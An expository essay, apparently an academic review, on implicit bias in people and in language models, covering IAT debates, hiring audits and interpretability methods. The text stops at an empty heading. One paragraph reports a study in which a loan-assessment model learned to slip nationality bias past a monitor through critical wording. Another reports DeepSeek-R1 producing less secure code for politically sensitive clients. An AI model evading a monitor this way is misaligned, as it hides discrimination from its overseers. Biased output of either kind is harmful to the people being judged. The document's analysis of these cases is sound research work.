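The French and Italian designs give good evidence that something about high-scoring managers and teachers harms the people under them. General incompetence doesn't explain this, because the other cashiers did as well as usual and the harm in maths fell on girls. But the researchers randomised who worked with whom, not the associations, so a manager's ordinary beliefs about minority workers could still be the cause. Both studies also make it hard to separate the person from the situation, because the biased manager is part of the cashier's situation and affects the cashier's output.

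### The bias of crowds

Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg proposed in *The Bias of Crowds* (2017) that implicit tests reveal more about places than about people. They compared bias to "the wave" at a baseball game, in which spectators stand and sit section by section. To predict whether a spectator is standing, it helps more to know where they are sitting and where the wave is than how they feel about waves. Similarly, a person's surroundings make certain thoughts come to mind more easily, and an IAT measures what comes to mind at that moment.

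Their 2021 reply to critics, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg's *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, lists three findings that are puzzling if implicit bias is an attitude people carry with them:

- Individual scores are unstable, but averages are very stable.
- Young children show as much implicit bias as adults, although their scores are no more stable.
- Scores predict outcomes weakly for individuals and strongly for places.

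On the situational view, children and adults score alike because they live in the same places, and the places change slowly.

The team's main evidence on stability comes from an earlier experiment at 18 colleges, in which students took an IAT before and after a delay. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.25 for individuals and 0.72 for campus averages. When the researchers randomly shuffled students into imaginary campuses, the correlation for campus averages fell to the level of the individual one. Averaging alone therefore did not produce the stability, so the campuses must have differed.

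Both numbers are somewhat uncertain. Greenwald and colleagues note that this experiment used fewer trials than they recommend. Fewer trials make individual scores less reliable, so 0.25 understates the stability of a full test. With only 18 campuses, the true correlation between averages could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

Payne's slides for the National Academies, *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, show that counties and states where a larger share of the population was enslaved in 1860 have higher average IAT bias today. The correlation is 0.37 for counties and 0.64 for states. Present-day segregation and racial gaps in poverty and social mobility statistically account for part of the link. *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism* (Galvan and Payne, 2024) addresses why discrimination persists even though openly prejudiced attitudes have declined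 since the 1960s. If people's associations reflect the inequality around them, those associations can persist even as people's stated views improve.

### How a weak measure gives a stable average

The contrast between people and places is less mysterious than it looks. Suppose that differences between places account for only 4 percent of the variance in scores. The other 96 percent comes from differences between residents and from noise. In the average of *n* residents, that 96 percent shrinks by a factor of *n*, while the place's own contribution stays the same. The reliability of the average is then

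$$\frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.96/n} = \frac{n(0.04)}{1 + (n-1)(0.04)}$$

For 500 people this gives

$$\frac{500(0.04)}{1 + 499(0.04)} = \frac{20}{20.96} \approx 0.95$$

| People tested in each place | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.81 |
| 500 | 0.95 |

This is the formula that gave 0.89 for eight tests of one person, with residents in place of repeated tests.

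Averaging scores raises their correlations with outcomes in the same way. Suppose the true level of bias in a place correlates at 0.70 with a local disparity, such as the racial gap in school suspensions. The score of one random resident will correlate with that disparity at only 0.70 × √0.04 = 0.14, but the average of 500 residents will correlate at 0.70 × √0.95 ≈ 0.68. The same underlying relation can therefore produce a weak correlation for single scores and a strong one for averages.

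The calculation doesn't depend on what produces the 4 percent. The averages would be equally stable whether places differ because their surroundings prompt different thoughts in whoever is there or because slightly more biased people live in some of them.

### Whether people or places carry the bias

Connor and Evers's main objection, in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, is that implicit bias belongs to individuals and that the IAT measures it with a lot of error, which averaging removes. They simulated individuals with somewhat different levels of bias, clustered in groups, and reproduced the patterns that Payne and colleagues found puzzling. When they removed the highest scorers from the most biased campuses and the lowest scorers from the least biased ones, the campus averages became less stable. They concluded that the stability had come from individuals.

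Payne and colleagues reply that a stable individual score may come from a stable situation. If some students walk past a Confederate monument every day, they may score higher each time they take the test. Removing their scores would make the campus average less stable, but the monument would still be the cause of those scores.

Connor and Evers also tried to show that the argument leads to an absurd conclusion. They averaged scores from Project Implicit, the website where millions of people have taken the IAT, by day of the week. Bias was highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays, and this pattern was almost perfectly stable, with a correlation of 0.95. Yet the weekday explained only 0.01 percent of the variation between scores, while a person's own earlier score explained 6 percent. If bias were a property of whichever grouping gave the most reliable averages, it would be a property of weekdays.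 Payne and colleagues accept the comparison and say that a real weekly cycle in discrimination would be worth knowing about.

Their reply seems right but limited, and Connor and Evers have the stronger argument about what stability proves. Averaging over enough people makes even a tiny difference stable, so stability can't show that situations matter more than people. Payne and colleagues say that the two sides agree on the statistics, and that they never meant that more of the variation lies between situations, only that the variation between situations is more systematic. That clarification removes much of the original contrast between people and places.

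Data on people who move could separate the two views. If surroundings produce the bias, newcomers should soon score like their new neighbours. If individuals carry it, they should keep their old level and shift the average of the place they move to. *County-to-county migration is associated with county-level racial bias in the United States* combines census data on migration with Project Implicit scores to test the second idea. It also cites evidence that people's biases don't change significantly in the first few months after a move. This favours the individual view, at least over short periods, but a new place may take longer than a few months to affect people's biases.

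Another recent study, *Legacies of Hate*, found the opposite of what one would expect from the situational view. Counties with more reminders of past Ku Klux Klan activity did not show more racial bias, and if anything people's attitudes there were more positive. The participants were visitors to Project Implicit, who choose to go there and so may not be typical of their county, but the study partly replicated the result in a survey without this problem. Reminders of a racist past may provoke opposition as well as stereotypes, and a theory that allows for both needs to predict which will happen where.

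Payne and colleagues point to research linking higher average bias in a region to police use of force, school discipline and racial gaps in health. But the people who took the test are mostly not the police officers, teachers or doctors involved. A high average may instead reflect segregation and poverty, which cause the disparities in other ways.

### Structural explanation

The philosopher Sally Haslanger defends a version of the situational view that doesn't depend on the IAT. In *Social structure, narrative and explanation* (2015), she argues that implicit bias alone can't explain lasting injustice, because people's choices depend on the positions they occupy and the options open to them.

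One of Haslanger's examples is a couple with equal talent and education who have a baby and can't afford childcare. Because women's jobs pay less on average, the family loses less income if the mother stops working, so she does. Neither parent needs to believe that women belong at home. If enough couples do the same, employers come to see women as likely to leave, and the pay gap that led to the choice continues. This mother's beliefs and desires explain why she resigned, but not why mothers in general resign more often than fathers.

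A simpler case, which Haslanger takes from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, shows why these are different questions. A teacher decides to give exactly one A, and Mary gets it because she wrote the best essay. The grading rule, not the quality of Mary's essay, explains why only one student got an A. Even if everyone had written better, there would still have been only one.

In hiring, the equivalent of the grading rule might be a requirement of unbroken employment, or a habit of filling posts through friends of current staff. Either can exclude a group whatever the recruiter thinks of it, so replacing the recruiter would change little. Structural explanation is strongest in cases like these. It is less suited to correspondence studies, where applications differ only in the name. A structure may explain why the name suggests something to the recruiter, but the name still has to affect someone's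 decision.

The most common reply to all situational views is that situations act only through minds. A monument, for example, can affect hiring only by affecting the people who review résumés. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this objection against Payne and colleagues in particular, because they leave open what kind of mental state a situation activates and how that state combines with a person's own traits to produce a biased act. Saying only that the surroundings made a thought accessible doesn't settle whether that thought is an association or a belief.

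The reply is correct, but the mental level still isn't the best level of explanation for every purpose. The wave also passes through the minds and legs of spectators, but where they sit predicts who is standing. If different recruiters in the same firm produce the same gap, the firm's procedures explain it better than any recruiter's beliefs do. The recruiter matters if the gap changes from one recruiter to another while the procedures stay the same. Kline and colleagues' finding that centralised firms had smaller racial gaps points toward procedures. The evidence from French supermarkets suggests that individual managers matter, since the same cashiers in the same store worked differently under different managers.

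Researchers can easily change the situation while keeping a language model exactly the same. This is hard with people, because a recruiter who decides again has new memories and a different mood. Two audits of Qwen3.5-397B got conflicting results, probably because the researchers asked different questions about different people. But Gao and colleagues gave every model the same applications and the same question, so the reversal they found after GPT-3.5-turbo has to come from something in the models.

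## Whether language models have beliefs and aims that explain their biases

The newer models may differ from GPT-3.5-turbo in their opinions of applicants, or in their aims. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have either. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a range of positions. The most sceptical is that attributing beliefs to a model is a category error. Fictionalists accept such attributions as a useful pretence. David Chalmers proposes looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble beliefs and desires without sharing every feature of the human kind. At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever argue that models have beliefs and intentions, because models plainly answer questions and nothing can answer a question without them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) comes close to this view, finding that almost all the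 theories of belief and desire it considers allow language agents to have both.

### Representing the world and acting on it

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether a model has internal states that represent the world and whether it tends to act on them as something with goals would. They argue that models meet the five main conditions philosophers have set for representation. Much of their evidence comes from a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules.

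- The states must carry information. From the model's activations alone, a separate program could tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent.
- They must affect what the system does. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.
- They must support sensible reasoning. The model could predict permissible moves even on boards that no legal game can reach.
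- Their structure must mirror the structure of what they represent. Here the evidence comes from GPT-3, which learned from examples of north and east in a grid and then correctly labelled south and west.
- Some process must have selected them for this job. Training keeps the settings that reduce prediction error, much as evolution keeps useful traits.

A system can meet these conditions to different degrees, and Goldstein and Levinstein concede that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. They also cite later work suggesting that the Othello model chooses moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles.

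Even a strong case that language models represent facts about the world would not explain a hiring gap. A model could represent that a name is common among Black Americans, and use that information when asked about names, without having any opinion of Black applicants. Explaining the gap by belief and desire also requires a state that favours or disfavours those applicants, and a goal that makes that state matter.

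Goldstein and Levinstein are much less confident about goals. Their best evidence is that coding agents, models that write and run software, can break a large task into parts, make a plan and revise it when a test fails. But the user sets the agent's goal, and each session usually starts without any memory of the last. Small changes in a prompt can also greatly change a model's behaviour, which they consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies but leave the matter open. Each session might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce all the different outputs.

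The first reply doesn't help much with bias. Gao and colleagues submitted every application separately, so the gaps they found are patterns across thousands of sessions. If the same opinion arises in each session, whatever produces that opinion explains the gaps better than the opinion itself. The second reply is more useful because it predicts that the gap should change when the user clearly wants something else.

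### Prediction as the standard

Dennett's intentional stance avoids some of these difficulties, because its only test is successful prediction. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's criterion that an intentional system is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from that stance. "Voluminously" matters because a belief should be a compact way to predict many different things, including things nobody has observed yet. List treats successful prediction as evidence of agency rather than as its definition, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

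*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a 2024 forum post, argues that the intentional stance is indispensable for understanding language models, although it adds nothing to our understanding of a hammer. One commenter replied that people can say a thermostat "wants" a warm room without expecting it to make long-term plans. "Wants" leads to different predictions for thermostats and humans, so saying that a model "wants" fairness predicts little until someone specifies what else should follow.

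List also offers a causal test. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted that way without it, and would still act that way with it in similar circumstances. If a belief explains a hiring gap, then removing the belief should close the gap, and the gap should remain when the question is reworded.

### Beliefs that change with the prompt

This test is hard to run on a model because a prompt can change the beliefs that the experimenter is trying to hold fixed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give an example from Google's Gemini in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to talk out of this identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. When other prompts assigned it roles, such as a secret agent guarding documents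 under the White House, asking it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues conclude that some prompts may really change a model's beliefs, while others only make it play a role.

This matters for hiring audits, many of which tell the model to act as a hiring manager. A gap in the results may then come from how the model portrays a hiring manager. An experimenter can test this by changing the role. Keita and colleagues found a gender gap in salary estimates in both of the roles they tried, so that gap, at least, does not depend on one role.

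Smith and colleagues also point out that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to predict the third. Researchers can safely guess that animals are moved by hunger and fear, so they can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. If a model answers "yes" more often for job applicants with Black names, it may believe these applicants are better and aim to hire the best, or believe everyone is equal and aim to help a disadvantaged group. Employers' tastes and beliefs are hard to separate for the same reason, but the problem is worse with a model that only answers questions, because researchers have no other behavior to compare with its answers.

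### What training statistics can explain

The fact that a language model learned by predicting the next word doesn't show that it lacks beliefs. A sceptic may say that the model only continues text in a statistically likely way, which leaves nothing for a belief to explain. Millière and Buckner call one version of this argument the "redescription fallacy", in which people infer that because a model learned by predicting the next word, predicting words is all it does. People who reason this way overlook later training and confuse how a system was shaped with what it now does. Similarly, a recruiter's upbringing may explain why the recruiter holds a belief, but it doesn't show that the recruiter has none.

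The statistical explanation is an alternative to the belief explanation only if training left the model with something narrower than a belief, such as a slight tendency to answer "yes" when certain names appear in a hiring question. An experimenter can test this by changing the question and checking how much of the pattern remains.

### Three explanations of one small gap

Gao and colleagues found a gap of about one point in favour of Black names in Qwen3.5-397B. The model might believe that Black applicants are better candidates, it might aim to correct injustice, or post-training might have shifted its response to these names. The last explanation concerns the model's history and doesn't rule out the other two, since post-training could have produced a belief or an aim. It is an alternative to them if it means that post-training changed the response to these names in familiar kinds of question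 without producing anything more general.

| Change to the experiment | It believes they are better candidates | It aims to correct injustice | Post-training caused a narrow shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for ratings, rankings or pay | Same direction, with higher ratings for job-related traits | Same direction where the answer affects the applicant, but no need for higher trait ratings | Gap may disappear or reverse |
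| Supply evidence that both groups perform equally well | Gap closes | Gap remains | No consistent response to the evidence |
| Supply evidence that this employer already favours Black applicants | Gap remains | Gap closes or reverses | No consistent response to the evidence |
| Move to a new task, such as lending | Gap only if the supposed strengths matter there | Gap wherever the group has faced discrimination | Probably little or no gap |
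| Signal race by something other than a name | Same direction | Same direction | Gap may disappear or reverse |

The two kinds of evidence distinguish a belief about performance from an aim to correct injustice, because the belief should respond to facts about performance and the aim to facts about who is being treated unfairly. Any added paragraph might change a model's answers, so the experimenter also needs a version with an irrelevant paragraph of the same length and a version that negates the finding in nearly the same words. A belief should respond differently to the finding and its negation.

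Such an experiment is feasible. For this model, 5.6 percent of the pairs in Gao and colleagues' audit were discordant and the gap was 1.04 points. If the share of discordant pairs stays the same, the number of pairs needed in each version, for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the gap has closed, is roughly

$$n \approx 2 \times 0.056 \times \left(\frac{2.8}{0.0104}\right)^2 \approx 8{,}100$$

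where 2.8 is the usual multiplier for that chance at the 5 percent significance level. Detecting that the gap has merely halved would take four times as many.

The narrow-shift explanation mostly predicts irregularity, so almost any untidy result can seem to support it. It needs a firmer test, such as giving the same applications to one model before and after post-training. Gao and colleagues didn't do this. They point to three successive OpenAI models, in which the gap favoured first white names, then Black names, then neither. They consider this consistent with post-training that first overcorrected and later improved. But these were separate models, which may also have differed in size and in the text they learned from.

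### What nineteen models did with names and dialect

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) comes closest to testing the three explanations. Törnberg put different names into 211 short biographical texts and asked 19 models 39 yes-or-no questions about the people described. All 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. Yet 18 of the 19 also rated them as less self-disciplined, by 6.0 points on average, and 18 rated them as less warm.

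These answers fit poorly with a belief that Black applicants are better candidates, because employers usually want self-discipline. Someone defending the belief explanation could suppose that the model credits Black applicants with some other strength that matters more, but they would have to name that strength and test whether the model attributes it to them.

In a second experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 short introductions in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. All 19 models rated the writers of the dialect versions as less hireable, by 30.5 points on average. This penalty was about ten times as large as the advantage that a Black name brought. If the models aimed to correct injustice toward Black Americans, they should have favored these writers too. Törnberg suggests that training corrected the bias that auditors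 can most easily see, a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily", and left less visible biases in place.

Many of the trait gaps are small, and the gap for self-discipline was statistically significant in only 7 models. All the models judged the same texts, so agreement among 18 of them is weaker evidence than 18 separate studies would be. The dialect versions may also have seemed less formal, and without a comparison to another non-standard dialect, it is unclear how much of the penalty was a response to race.

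The models might also have the aim but fail to notice that it applies, just as a person committed to racial fairness might mark down a cover letter for its grammar without thinking about race. But if the supposed aim operates only when a name appears in a hiring question, we would expect the same behavior from the narrow shift alone, and calling it an aim adds nothing to the explanation.

Other evidence also counts against the idea that a model has a single opinion of each group. Young and Matthews cite a study by Tonneau and colleagues, with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The choice of cue could even reverse the direction of the measured bias. Qwen3.5-397B's gap also did not reappear in Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings and rankings. Of the three explanations, a narrow shift fits these findings best,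 although the evidence that post-training caused it is still indirect.

### The developer's intentions

If post-training did cause the shift, the developers may or may not have intended it, and their intentions are separate from whatever the model learned. A model may favour some names even though the company wanted it to treat them all equally. Even if a company deliberately trains a model to favour a group, the model may learn only a simple response to names, without having any aim.

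Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to assess loan applications, using invented data that rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities. One copy of the model summarised each application, and another read the summary and made the decision. A monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. The researchers built the bias into the data on purpose, but that doesn't show whether the model planned to conceal anything. Smith and colleagues, who discuss the case, think a reflex is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but say it would take further investigation to tell.

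#### DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

The opposite problem arises when researchers observe a model's behaviour and must guess what its developer intended. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the client, in 121 combinations. It sent each version five times and had another language model score the code for security. The scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy on 85 responses that a person also scored.

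DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of its responses when the prompt had no added details. Lawfare reports 16 percent for a Western open model in the same test, so DeepSeek-R1's baseline rate was not unusually high. The rate rose to 27.2 percent when the prompt described the client as an industrial control system based in Tibet, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43 percent in relative terms. Each combination produced only 250 responses, so if the baseline also rests on 250, a rough 95 percent interval for the increase runs from 1 to 16 points. The true increase may well be smaller than 8 points, since CrowdStrike picked this result from many. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code for prompts that mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

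VentureBeat described DeepSeek as "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", which implies a purpose. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for this purpose might have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative things. That association could then have lowered the quality of its code without anyone planning it.

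The details mostly suggest that the flaws are a side effect rather than sabotage. In one example, the model was asked for PHP code for a Tibetan financial institution and wrote code that was not valid PHP. A saboteur would want code that the victim could run. The model also openly refused 45 percent of requests for Falun Gong, which would put a user on guard. The flaws in a website for Uyghurs look more suspicious, because the model left the administration page and user data open to anyone, while a similar site for football fans had milder flaws. Still, a missing login check is a common kind of mistake and can happen without a plan.

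DeepSeek may well have intended the refusals, or at least the general policy behind them, without intending the insecure code. CrowdStrike wrote the prompts itself and ran the downloadable model directly, without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the tendency to refuse must come from training. That tendency also fits Chinese legal requirements for content.

Comparing the model with a version from before any political training would show whether that training caused the flaws, but not whether DeepSeek wanted them. Establishing intent would require records of the training or accounts from people who took part in it. Comparing results for other disliked groups would also help, because if negative associations are responsible, code for the Islamic State should also be more flawed, whether or not DeepSeek had any reason to sabotage it. CrowdStrike included that group in its tests, but its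 report gives no separate figure for it.

None of this shows whether the model is hostile to Falun Gong. To test that, an experimenter could ask the model to write a program for a government office that monitors the movement. If the model aims to harm Falun Gong, it should write good code for the office. If the name alone lowers the quality of its code, the office should get bad code too.

### When talk of beliefs and aims adds something

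In that experiment, attributing an aim leads to a prediction that does not follow from the association. Smith and colleagues give an everyday example in which attributing a belief is just as informative. A programmer notices that Gemini "thinks" a project uses one software package manager when it actually uses another. Attributing this belief to Gemini explains several mistakes at once, predicts which further commands will fail, and suggests that one corrective sentence in the prompt will fix them all. Describing the model's activations would be far more cumbersome and no more useful to the programmer.

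If the only evidence that "Qwen prefers Black applicants" is the one-point gap, the statement restates the gap in psychological terms without explaining it. It gives no basis for predicting how Qwen would estimate pay, judge a loan application or respond to a cover letter in dialect. The same goes for "DeepSeek-R1 dislikes Tibetans". Such statements begin to explain something when they correctly predict a result that nobody used in arriving at them and that a narrower account gets wrong.

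Models that carry out a whole hiring process, from finding candidates to arranging interviews, would provide a better test of whether an aim explains the bias than models that answer "yes" or "no". If a model aims to correct injustice, it might advertise in more places, and if the employer blocked one way of pursuing that aim, it should look for another. If post-training has only shifted its response to names, the bias should appear when it judges a named applicant, and removing one of those steps should not lead it to try anything else.

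## Whether associations and internal representations drive a model's decisions

Researchers have two main ways to look for what produces a model's biased decisions. They can measure which ideas the model links with a group and check whether those links predict its decisions. Or they can edit the model's internal representation of an applicant and see whether the decision changes.

### The word-association and relative-decision tests

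Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the IAT for models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Instead of timing responses, their word-association test gives the model a shuffled list of words and tells it to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{stereotypical words given to A}}{\text{all words given to A}} + \frac{\text{stereotypical words given to B}}{\text{all words given to B}} - 1$$

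The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no stereotype. In one answer, GPT-4 sorted fourteen school subjects between "girl" and "boy". It assigned five of the seven arts subjects to "girl" and five of the seven sciences to "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43. When it sorted words between "white" and "black", it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for the maximum score of 1.

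The relative-decision test uses the same material but has the model make a choice. For example, the model might write short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then recommend which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The score is the share of decisions that disadvantage the stereotyped group, so 0.5 is neutral.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health and age. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and four open models based on Llama. Both associations and decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but the decisions were less biased than the associations. GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on standard tests, where it correctly answered "not enough info" to 98 percent of ambiguous questions. All eight models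 date from 2023 or 2024, and developers have since replaced them.

In people, IAT scores predict behaviour only weakly. To test whether association scores predict a model's decisions better, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 the association test and the decision test in a single prompt. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. If the chance of a discriminatory decision were 50 percent at a score of 0, it would be about 73 percent at a score of 1.

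This probably overstates how well associations predict decisions in general. GPT-4's own word pairings were already in the text it was continuing when it made its decision, so it may just have stayed consistent with them. The decisions also concerned much the same subjects as the word test. The bias was smaller when the researchers asked about one person at a time instead of a pair. GPT-4 answered "yes" 91 percent of the time when asked whether female students should study science, and 100 percent of the time for the humanities.

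### Knowing a stereotype and relying on it

A person who rejects a stereotype can still complete it on request, and the same may be true of a model asked to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding". The test may show that the model has learned the stereotype without showing that the stereotype affects its decisions. Jessica, in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog, argues that models need some of this information, for instance that men have historically worked outside the home more often than women. Bai and colleagues partly agree, because a model without such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

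Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, gave people a timed IAT and models the word test. Both linked Straattaal, a Dutch street language with many borrowed words, to people with a migration background. But the researchers consider it debatable whether the word test measures anything comparable to people's implicit attitudes. Bai and colleagues also warn against comparing the two tests directly, because the IAT relies on reaction times and their test on openly stated pairings. Reasoning before answering lowers some models' scores on the word test, according to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

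Associations also appear when nobody asks for a pairing. In a 2024 study summarised by Oldenhof and colleagues, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues asked models for adjectives describing the speaker of a sentence. The models gave more negative adjectives for sentences in African American English than for sentences with the same meaning in Standard American English. Törnberg later tested nineteen models, which rated writers of this dialect as much less hireable. *Guilt by Association* (2026) had nine models guess a person's gender from a sentence that mentioned a gendered concept. Concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" guesses from 14 to 35 percent, even when the person did not actively engage with the concept.

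But guessing someone's gender is different from deciding how to treat them. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured models' guesses and decisions separately, using Chilean surnames that suggest an elite or an ordinary background. Eight recent models first divided 100 probability points among the kinds of school or university that someone with a given surname might have attended. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high-status institutions 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones, and the gap was statistically clear in seven of the eight models.

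The models then scored invented candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with each candidate appearing under both kinds of surname. In five models, including Gemini, any effect of the surname was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Estimates for the other three models were less precise but showed no consistent advantage for elite names. Models with stronger associations did not reliably show larger effects on decisions. The correlation was 0.20, but with eight models the true value could be from about −0.6 to 0.8. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.07, which makes a strong link unlikely.

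The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Abdullah X's candidates came with four kinds of relevant evidence, and most of the prompts stated how much weight to give each. In Bai and colleagues' workshop example, only the stereotype favoured Julia or Ben for either topic. An association may settle a choice when little else would, much as race affected human evaluators mainly when an applicant was neither outstanding nor plainly unqualified.

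### Black as a race and black as a colour

The strongest racial associations that Bai and colleagues found involved the words "black" and "white", and African names produced weaker ones. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, suspected that models were treating these words as colours. They had Llama 3 70B pair words with guilt, weapons and unpleasant things, and counted how often it made the stereotypical choice. A model choosing at random would do so half the time.

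| Words to pair | Stereotypical pairings after post-training |
|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | 91.4% |
| The same words, marked as colours | 93.6% |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | 38.5% |

Before post-training, the figure for "black" and "white" was 64.1 percent, so post-training strengthened this association even though it cut the model's agreement with openly stated stereotypes from 50 to 8 percent. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, the team replaced the activations for the two words with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", and stereotypical pairings fell from 97 to 71 percent.

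Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That is a reasonable way to judge what a user sees, but it doesn't show that the model links Black *people* with guilt. When the test used names instead, the model showed a slight bias in the opposite direction. A high score on the "black" and "white" version is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will treat an applicant called DeShawn.

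### Reading, removing and adding a direction

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, its activations. To find where a model encodes race, researchers average the activations for texts with Black names, do the same for similar texts with white names, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. An activation's position along it is

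$$p = v \cdot u, \qquad u = \frac{r_B - r_W}{\lVert r_B - r_W \rVert}$$

where *v* is the activation, and *r*<sub>B</sub> and *r*<sub>W</sub> are the two averages.

Suppose white names average 3 on this scale and Black names 5. If a new application scores 5.2, a researcher can guess that it has a Black name. This method, called probing, shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it, or may even give an answer that contradicts it. According to *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), models that handle images represented nurses and florists as female internally, yet some or most of them answered "male" when forced to choose.

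To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher can remove it by setting every application to the midpoint, 4, and then rerun the decisions. If the gap between groups closes, the model was using something along that direction. If the gap remains, the model may not use race, or it may encode race in another form that the edit missed.

The researcher can also add to the signal, which is called steering, for example by raising it from 3 to 5 for an application with a white-sounding name. If the decision changes, the signal could affect the outcome, but this doesn't show that it normally does. Similarly, a loud enough noise would change a recruiter's decisions even if ordinary office chatter had no effect on them.

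### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied removal to an actual gap in interview rates. They gave models IT résumés that differed only in the applicant's name and pronouns, along with instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gaps were small. When they added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name and culture or a rule to accept only the top 10 percent, the gaps rose to as much as 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

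The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted all the language about diversity from Meta's description, and one of the four instructions they used explicitly forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups. Both facts are evidence against the explanation that the models were trying to give the employer the diverse workforce it seemed to want.

Karvonen and Marks found the race and gender directions using a separate set of invented scenarios. They set the activations of four open models to the midpoint along these directions, at every layer and every word. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on résumés that had no names but mentioned a historically Black college or a mainly white one. Because the directions came from other cues, these models seem to represent race similarly whether it comes from a name or a college.

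This is good evidence that the models were using information along these directions, although the edit probably changed something else too. In the realistic setting, it raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate by 13.5 points, from 53.5 to 67 percent. Even if the racial and gender gaps had both been 12 points, closing them entirely by raising the lower groups would have increased the average by only 12 points.

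Sun and colleagues reduced a bias by adding race to a model's activations, whereas Karvonen and Marks reduced one by removing it. Both results make sense if recognising race pushes post-trained models toward answers that favour Black people. Adding race would then counteract a stereotype in the pairing task, and removing it would cancel an advantage in hiring.

### Before and after post-training

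In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared the same models before and after post-training, which Gao and colleagues' audit did not do. Each prompt explicitly stated the race, gender and disability status of two candidates, and the model chose one. Post-trained models chose Black candidates about 8 percent more often than otherwise identical white ones, and women 13 percent more often than men. They chose disabled candidates 6 percent less often than non-disabled ones.

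In ten matched pairs of models, post-training made the advantages for Black and female candidates about five times as large. This supports the view that post-training causes the shift. But post-training also multiplied the weight the models gave to qualifications by roughly 3.4 to 4.5, and they had barely responded to qualifications before. Much of the increase in the advantages may therefore come from models learning to respond to the content of résumés in general, which would also enlarge a slight preference they already had.

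Wang and colleagues also changed one label in the text given to Olmo-3-32B, such as "White" to "Black", and measured how far this shifted the model's internal activations toward choosing the candidate. By the last layer, post-training had increased this shift for Black and female candidates and slightly reduced it for disabled ones. Because the researchers changed only the label and did not amplify the resulting difference in activations, they measured a difference that arises when the model reads real text.

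### Adding race to mortgage decisions

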